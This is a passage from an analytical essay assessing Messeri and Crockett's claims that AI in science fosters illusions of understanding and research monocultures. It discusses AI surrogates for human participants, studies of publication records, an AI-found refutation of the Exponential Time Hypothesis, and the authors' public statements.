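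A "monoculture of knowing" develops when the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the rest. Something similar happened in psychology, where cheap online studies made questionnaires more common and direct measures of behaviour less common. In *Doing more but learning less*, Cummings (2024) reports Crockett's prediction that convincing Surrogates would likewise make face-to-face experiments less common, because they are slower and more expensive. Scientists would then be prone to the illusion of exploratory breadth, the mistaken belief that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. Messeri's own method, ethnography, is among those at risk. She told Bender and Hanna that it "does not scale", which she thinks is why anthropology ranks so low among the social sciences.

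*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) points out that this can happen even when scientists do not consciously defer to AI. Building a tool involves dozens or hundreds of judgements about what data to include and what to measure. Another team that uses the tool inherits these judgements, usually without seeing them.

In a "monoculture of knowers", AI replaces scientists with different backgrounds and training. The accompanying illusion of objectivity is the mistake of thinking that AI used as an Oracle or Arbiter has no standpoint, or that AI used as a Surrogate can represent everyone's. The argument comes from feminist science studies. When nearly all scientists belonged to the same social groups, they mistook their shared outlook for neutrality, and it became visible only when people from other groups joined them. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to hide standpoints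 again, because it carries those of its developers and its training data.

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, supports part of this, arguing that machine learning cannot draw any conclusion without concepts or theory that people bring to it. But Andrews also denies that this sets machine learning apart from other scientific tools, while the argument in the Nature paper depends on AI being at least somewhat different from them. The paper bases this difference on scientists' plans to use AI at every stage of research and to treat it as a superhuman colleague, which they don't do with a microscope. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, object to the idea that AI replaces people, since people still design and use the models. This is true, but if a few teams design the models everyone uses,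 those teams' outlook spreads.

### How well the links hold

Messeri and Crockett argue that trust in AI makes researchers overconfident, and that this overconfidence leads to the spread of AI-based research, the loss of other kinds, and worse science. Some steps in this argument are stronger than others.

Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective or difficult, or when they had too much to do. They infer that scientists will trust AI too, because research has all these features. But the evidence comes largely from lay people, and scientists learn to be suspicious of their instruments. Messeri and Crockett list as open questions whether expertise protects against the illusions and whether studies of trust in AI "have an expiration date".

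Scholars also disagree about how much a scientist must be able to see inside an AI system before trusting it. Inkeri Koskinen had argued that the available accounts of scientific knowledge depend on trust between scientists, and that AI does not fit them. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, answered that such trust does not require full transparency. Scientists rely on colleagues and equipment they can't fully inspect. If Peters is right, a model's opacity alone doesn't make trusting it a mistake, and critics have to show what is wrong in the particular case.

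The evidence for overconfidence has the same limitation. People who looked up explanations on the internet overrated what they knew without it, and so did students who answered test questions with AI assistance. This is decent evidence of a human tendency that scientists presumably share, but scientists also have referees, rivals and failed experiments to correct them. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* makes a similar objection to a different article on scientists' illusions, arguing that it mistakes individual limitations for failures of the whole system. Messeri and Crockett can answer that a monoculture would remove many of the people who do the correcting, but that answer works only if the monoculture arrives. Their best evidence about working scientists comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who found machine-learning errors in hundreds of papers across more than a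 dozen fields. These errors show that researchers were too optimistic about their models, but not what the researchers thought they understood.

AI-based research was clearly already spreading in 2024, but its displacement of other research was a forecast, and the opposite could happen. Seager's undergraduates spent their summer cleaning data and never reached their question about stars. A tool that did the cleaning would have given them time for it. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) goes further and proposes AI as an "alien" intelligence that looks where human scientists don't. It simulates the human crowd and then builds methods to avoid it, but acknowledges that most AI in science relies on the same few designs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) shares the concern about narrowing and cites early findings that point that way, but reports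 no consensus on the size of the risk.

Messeri and Crockett treat citations inconsistently in the last step of their argument. To show that diversity improves science, they point to studies in which mixed teams produced more highly cited work. But they also report that papers using AI get more citations, and they take this as a sign that AI is spreading, not that it improves understanding. If citations measure quality, they are evidence for the benefits of AI too. The studies of how well mixed teams solve problems are better support for the claim about diversity.

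### Whether better models would help

The boldest claim in the paper is that better AI will not remove these risks. Messeri and Crockett write in one place that the risks are "likely to persist" as models improve, and in another that more sophisticated models cannot overcome the illusions. The first, milder claim is easier to defend. They reason that whom scientists trust and which questions they pursue are social matters, and that scientists will trust a system even more if it rarely errs and seems human. Messeri told Bender and Hanna that she and Crockett had set hallucinations aside, assumed that the visions came true, and asked what science would then be like.

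This works well for the monoculture of knowers, since a flawless program that everyone uses would still embody one set of choices. It works less well for the illusion of explanatory depth, the gap between how much people think they understand and how much they do, because a better model could narrow that gap by teaching them something. In the hospital example, a better system might show the doctor that the prediction depends on the scanner. Chen, Grimm and colleagues observe in *Machine understanding* that new systems seem to be expanding what machines understand. Users don't automatically gain that understanding, but they have more to learn from. The illusion of breadth should also weaken as AI becomes able to handle more kinds of question.

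Researchers could test the claim about explanatory depth by giving scientists AI tools of differing quality, taking the tools away, and asking the scientists to explain a phenomenon and predict what would happen if conditions changed. If the scientists' confidence matched their performance more closely after using better tools, Messeri and Crockett would be wrong about explanatory depth. To test the claim about monocultures, researchers would have to compare fields that adopted AI early with similar fields that did not, and see whether topics and methods narrowed. Messeri and Crockett propose neither test. Without one, their claim is very hard to refute, because both a model's errors and the trust it earns by avoiding them count as dangers.

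### What they recommend

Messeri and Crockett do not reject AI in science. They call it low-risk for routine tasks, such as writing emails, and for work that users have the expertise to check, such as code they could have written themselves given enough time. In *AI and unintended consequences*, Harvey reports Messeri's view that AI can take over busy work, and that scientists should ask whether they should use it as well as whether they can. Crockett also accepted AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a real success, but endorsed a commentary by Jennifer Listgarten that called it an extremely rare one that depended on an unusually suitable dataset, a claim that was easier to defend in April 2024 than it is now.

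Messeri and Crockett advise scientists to be clear about which of the four visions they are pursuing and to work in teams with varied training and backgrounds. They also urge caution with commercial models, whose makers keep the details secret and have their own goals, and they want scientists to learn some science and technology studies and philosophy of science along with technical skills.

Most of this is advice to individuals and teams, and Messeri and Crockett admit that it cannot prevent a monoculture. Even experts who use AI well will publish more and so help AI-based work spread. Crockett's suggestion in Scientific American fits the problem better. Funders, journals and universities could support a deliberate mixture of methods, and perhaps reserve money for research that AI can't do. When asked what that research was, Crockett named qualitative work and "any research about human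 thought and behavior". But the second category would include Crockett's own studies of outrage, which depended on machine learning. A funder would need a narrower rule, such as one limiting the money to studies in which researchers meet their participants.

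## AI surrogates, later evidence and public positions, 2025 and 2026

Of the four roles that scientists imagined for AI, the first to bother Messeri and Crockett was the Surrogate, a stand-in for human research participants. In 2023, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published *Can AI language models replace human participants?* by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, which explored when such a swap might work. In 2025, the same journal published Crockett and Messeri's warning against it, *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*.

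*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the two main ways researchers make AI surrogates. They can give a model someone's age, gender and education, describe an experiment, and ask how a person like that would respond. Or they can give it one individual's old survey answers and interview transcripts, and ask it to predict what that individual would do. The second kind is called a "digital twin". A large part of the appeal is that surrogates are cheaper than human participants. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) mentions a study that spent $2,125 on surrogates for exploratory work that would have cost an estimated $375,000 with people.

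Some researchers also have a scientific motive for using surrogates. Psychologists have mostly studied "WEIRD" people, those from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and these researchers hope surrogates will stand in for everyone else. Crockett and Messeri think surrogates will instead entrench the habits that made psychology narrow, and encourage an "illusion of generalizability", the belief that a finding applies more widely than it does.

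### Ten dollars and a stranger

Messeri's usual example is the dictator game. One player receives money, for example $10, and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep everything, so researchers treat the gift as a measure of generosity.

To run the game on a language model, a researcher puts the instructions in a prompt, asks for an amount, and repeats this many times. If the model's average matches the $3 that people give on average, the researcher has reproduced a human result without human participants, and may then feel justified in using the model for a game that no one has played yet.

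On the 2026 panel at Data & Society, Messeri accepted that models can match people on games like this, and asked why it had been so easy. She traced the answer to experimental psychologists' efforts to control the messy human in the laboratory. They first held people's heads still with chin rests, then sat them at computers where they could only point and click. Later they moved the experiments to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which brought in more varied people but kept the pointing and clicking. By the time language models arrived, a "participant" was someone who read text on a screen and sent back a short reply, which is also what a chatbot does.

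Crockett calls such research DEAD, short for decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied. Ross (2026) reports in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* that Crockett used the acronym in a keynote on a joint project with Messeri, and called the $10 game a "narrow sliver" of human generosity. Someone who keeps all $10 may still be generous in other ways, such as driving a sick neighbour to hospital every week.

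This argument is better than the usual complaint that the models get things wrong, because it holds even when they get things right. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, found that language models did not behave like people even in a simple scenario, and that their answers were inconsistent. But later models may not have these failures, and a criticism that relies on them would then no longer apply.

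Centaur shows how quickly that can happen. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million human responses from 160 psychology studies, and it closely predicted responses in experiments outside its training data. The Stanford cognitive scientist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times (2025) that it was the first model to do all these tasks "just like a human subject". Yet Nautilus reports that Centaur rated cutting off a village elder's beard to *shame* him as morally equivalent to cutting it off to *shave* him. A later model could easily get this right, so this error is weak evidence against AI surrogates in general.

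A finding about reading speed is more awkward for supporters of surrogates. People read unlikely words more slowly, so a model that predicts the next word can also predict reading times. The language scientists Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen note that until 2022, models that were better at predicting words were also better at predicting how long people took to read them, but that this relation has since reversed. People struggle with some sentences because they run out of working memory, and the newer models have so much memory that they underestimate the difficulty. The better models were worse surrogates in this case, which supports Messeri and Crockett's claim that progress won't remove every risk.

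Psychology had this problem before AI surrogates, so it is fair to ask what they add to it. Experimenters remove context on purpose, to isolate one cause at a time, and the dictator game does no harm unless someone treats it as a measure of generosity in general. Crockett and Messeri answer that surrogates would confine the field to simple computer tasks, because researchers can check a surrogate only against human data they already have, and most of that now comes from such tasks. The psycholinguist who wrote the Nautilus essay gives a good example from her student days, when she helped develop a way to track people's eyes as they followed spoken instructions. Almost nothing was known then about how speech affects eye movements, so a language model would have had nothing to extrapolate from.

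### A thousand agents from two-hour interviews

Digital twins seem to meet part of this criticism, since each one represents a particular person with a history. A team at Stanford built about a thousand of them. Messeri said at Data & Society that an AI agent interviewed each person for two hours, and that each person also completed surveys and supplied demographic information. The team built the twins from this material, then tested whether they reproduced human behaviour in economic games.

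Messeri objected that the agents were tested with the same sort of game as before, which reduced a two-hour life story to a point-and-click participant. She also objected that the AI interviewer spoke roughly half the words in the interviews, whereas an anthropologist talks much less and tries to get the other person to tell a story. She suspected that it was padding its turns with flattery, and she doubted that the people validating the agents knew what a qualitative interview is for.

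The first complaint is stronger. The word count is a reasonable warning sign, but an interviewer can talk too much and still learn a great deal, and only the transcripts could show whether this one did. The team also wanted the interviews for prediction rather than ethnography. A fairer test of the agents would use something the games leave out, such as whether an agent can predict what the person it represents does over the following year.

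### Replacing participants or reaching more of them

*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to the surrogates paper, calls Crockett and Messeri's critique "correct but incomplete". Its author thinks they fail to distinguish between replacing participants with language models and using the models as tools to make more varied participants easier to study. Psychology studies a narrow range of people because cross-cultural studies are expensive, marginalised communities resist the usual recruitment, and people from the past cannot take part. A model could lower these barriers as long as researchers check its output against humans, and the reply offers a framework for deciding when to use one.

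The distinction is sound, and Crockett seems to accept it. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) says that advances in language models let the lab pursue questions that were out of reach a few years ago, and recommends building automated tools for specific scientific tasks, preferably on open-source models. The disagreement is then mainly about which use will become more common. But historical populations, which are on the reply's list, are a hard case. Nobody can check a model of medieval villagers against the real ones, so the tool easily turns back into a surrogate.

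Keeping real people in a study doesn't guarantee variety either. *Closing the Empirical Loop* presents an AI system that designed, ran, analysed and wrote up an online psychology experiment with 288 human participants, in about 17 hours of running time, excluding data collection. Its makers repeated this across three studies. The system replaced the researchers, but the participants were still people taking part on a screen. If such systems make online experiments nearly free, psychology could narrow in the way Crockett and Messeri fear, even without AI surrogates.

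### What publication records show

Messeri told the Data & Society audience that she and Crockett had expected to wait five years to learn whether their 2024 paper was on the right track. After two years, she said, there was "ample empirical evidence" that *some* of the changes were happening. She did not name the studies. Crockett's 2026 essay cites one study for the claim about monocultures, which is by far the largest test of the idea.

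In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on titles and abstracts, and checked its classifications against those of expert readers. The model identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

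There is little doubt that individual scientists who used AI were "producing more." They published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI were expected to lead a project 1.37 years sooner.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a program that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured how wide a region each sample covered. At the median, the region was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. AI use was heaviest where data were plentiful, as one would expect in a "monoculture of knowing".

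Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another, and found that this happened 22% less often around AI papers. For example, ten papers that cite the same original form 45 pairs. If one paper cited the other in nine of those pairs, a 22% reduction would leave about seven. The researchers call the result "lonely crowds", meaning that many people work on related topics but engage little with one another's work.

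These findings are useful, but they don't show that science has narrowed by 4.63%, although the abstract is worded that way. The study compares AI papers with other papers. Adding a small, tightly packed group of papers to a large, spread-out one doesn't make the whole less spread out. For science to narrow, AI papers would have to displace papers that would have been written on other topics, and this comparison can't detect that. Messeri and Crockett predicted this displacement, and it remains mostly a prediction. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

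The study's dates are also a problem, because most of the period came before chatbots and the results for generative AI are preliminary. The pattern is therefore older than the prediction it is supposed to confirm. This supports the mechanism Messeri and Crockett proposed, which seems to have operated for decades, but it is weak evidence that language models have changed anything. The study also leaves out psychology, the field of the surrogates paper.

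Even a real loss of topics would not prove a loss of understanding. If fifty teams gave up fifty unrelated planets to work on GJ 1214b, whose composition Seager's group could not settle, astronomy would cover fewer topics but might learn what that planet is made of. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work can help replication and produce solid answers sooner. One of their results also points away from narrowing, since the papers that cite a given AI paper cover slightly more ground (3.46%) than those that cite other papers. Publication databases do not record what scientists believe they understand, so this kind of evidence does not test the illusions of understanding, the most original part of the 2024 paper.

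### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A very different case came in October 2026 from mathematics and computer science, which Hao and colleagues also excluded. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle consisting of a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition names three of the variables, as in "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, so 20 variables give about a million and 40 give about a trillion.

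In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method can do fundamentally better than this. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A clever programmer might reduce c, but never to zero. Researchers then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are also hard.

An OpenAI model refuted it. Lance Fortnow gives the details in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out some smaller factors, the new algorithm's running time is

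2^O(n · log log n ÷ √log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any constant c. OpenAI also supplied a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic posted a separate refutation that its own model had found.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It will therefore never be useful for practical problems such as scheduling, and nearly all of its value lies in what people learn from it. That makes it a good test of Messeri and Crockett's argument.

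People at first understood only part of the proof in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose page carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". A machine-checked proof establishes that a statement is true, but a reader can accept it without seeing why it works. The 2024 paper described the same gap for results supported by "Accuracy = 97%", though Lean's approval is much stronger evidence.

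But the gap began to close within two days of OpenAI's announcement, when Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler follow-up proof that gave up the best possible bound, and Fortnow told readers to start with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The refutation also reopened questions, such as whether the obvious way to find a group of k mutually connected points in a network is essentially the best. Computer scientists had thought it was, provided the hypothesis held, and it may still be, but they need a new reason to think so.

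Even before AI, mathematicians could check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student in 1985 on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. He adds that AI can *increase* understanding, because readers can now ask it for help with a difficult step.

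Crockett discussed OpenAI's mathematical work in the November keynote and quoted a Dartmouth professor's view that what matters is what it takes to solve a problem and "what you learn in the process". For the hypothesis, at least, people learned a good deal after the machine had finished. But that case was unusually favourable, because the problem was famous and very able people dropped what they were doing to explain the answer. OpenAI had released 712 papers on a single day earlier that month, and most of them are unlikely to attract someone like O'Donnell to explain them. Psychology also has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, so a psychologist with a surprising result from a thousand digital twins can't have a computer certify that it is true of people.

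So the case counts against a general rule that more AI means less understanding, but it fits the more limited claim that understanding takes extra human work, which somebody has to want to do. It is more of a problem for the complaint in Crockett's 2026 essay about "overhyped claims of superhuman" abilities, because an AI had settled a question that specialists had failed to settle for 27 years. Messeri and Crockett took a wiser approach in 2024, when they assumed that the promises would come true and asked what would follow.

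### Inevitability, taste and replacement

Messeri's public statements are more political than her papers. She told Scientific American in 2024 that press coverage presents AI in science as preordained, when people are choosing it. She said that stories of inevitability come from "mistaking the desire by some for a prophecy for all". She also wanted universities and publishers that make deals with AI companies to be open about who pays and who benefits.

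She is right that people make these choices, but some have far more power over them than others. Nicole Nelson, an STS scholar on the same Data & Society panel, had watched laboratory biologists reluctantly take up AI tools for fear of being left behind, and so help to create the future they feared. For any one of them, the change is effectively inevitable. An argument against inevitability has to be addressed to funders and universities to have much effect.

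On the panel Messeri also objected to the word "taste". She had heard a co-founder of Anthropic say in an interview that the company now looked for programmers with the best taste, more than the best training. When the interviewer pressed him, he used the word as a substitute for experience. Messeri found this offensive because it reduces hard-earned expertise to a gut feeling. Another panellist, the machine-learning researcher Kristin Branson, wondered what a programmer of forty years knows that a coding bot doesn't. Messeri replied that talk of taste is a way to avoid answering that question.

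It may be, but "taste" can also be read more kindly. Much expertise is judgement that experts can't put into words, and Messeri appealed to something similar when she said that the validators of AI interviews lacked "tacit knowledge". She needs to distinguish the two by where the judgement comes from. People acquire tacit knowledge through years of practice beside others who have it, while "taste" suggests that some people simply have good judgement and that nobody needs to pay to train the rest.

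Besides the Stanford study, Messeri discussed 81,000 interviews that Anthropic had conducted with AI. As she recalled, the company had called the result the largest qualitative study ever. She admitted that she had only scrolled through it quickly, but said it was *quantitative* analysis of a very large body of language. Qualitative researchers work out what a remark means from the person and situation it came from, and no one can do that for 81,000 people. Her point about method seems correct, though the interviews could still show how common a view is. She partly blamed anthropologists for explaining their own methods so badly.

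She distinguished most firmly between tools that augment universities and laboratories and tools that replace them. She said that companies and some politicians talk of "democratizing" science, but that some of them mean getting rid of the university and moving everything onto a platform they control. She wants scholars to insist on augmentation as the bare minimum.

The line between augmenting and replacing scientists is clear for institutions but much less clear for the people in them. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The gap was smaller for senior scientists, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. They can't establish that AI caused the difference. If it did, AI would have augmented the heads of these laboratories while replacing some of the students universities need in order to have experts later.

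### What is on record about AI safety

Much of the AI safety debate concerns whether advanced systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Messeri and Crockett write about epistemic risk, the risk of holding false beliefs. The closest link between the two is a reference in the *Nature* paper to "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 article in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson. Its title raises the question of who decides what counts as a danger, which an STS scholar would ask of any field. Citing the article does not commit Messeri to a position on how likely a catastrophe is.

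The word "existential" comes up once, when Scientific American asked whether AI could, at worst, pose an existential threat to the human production of scientific knowledge. Crockett said that this was no overstatement. Crockett has also written of "fantasies of 'superintelligent' general purpose systems" that could replace scientists, in an essay that credits conversations with Messeri and thanks her for comments. In the interview and on the panel, Messeri herself discussed knowledge, jobs and the power of technology companies, and gave no estimate of catastrophic risk.
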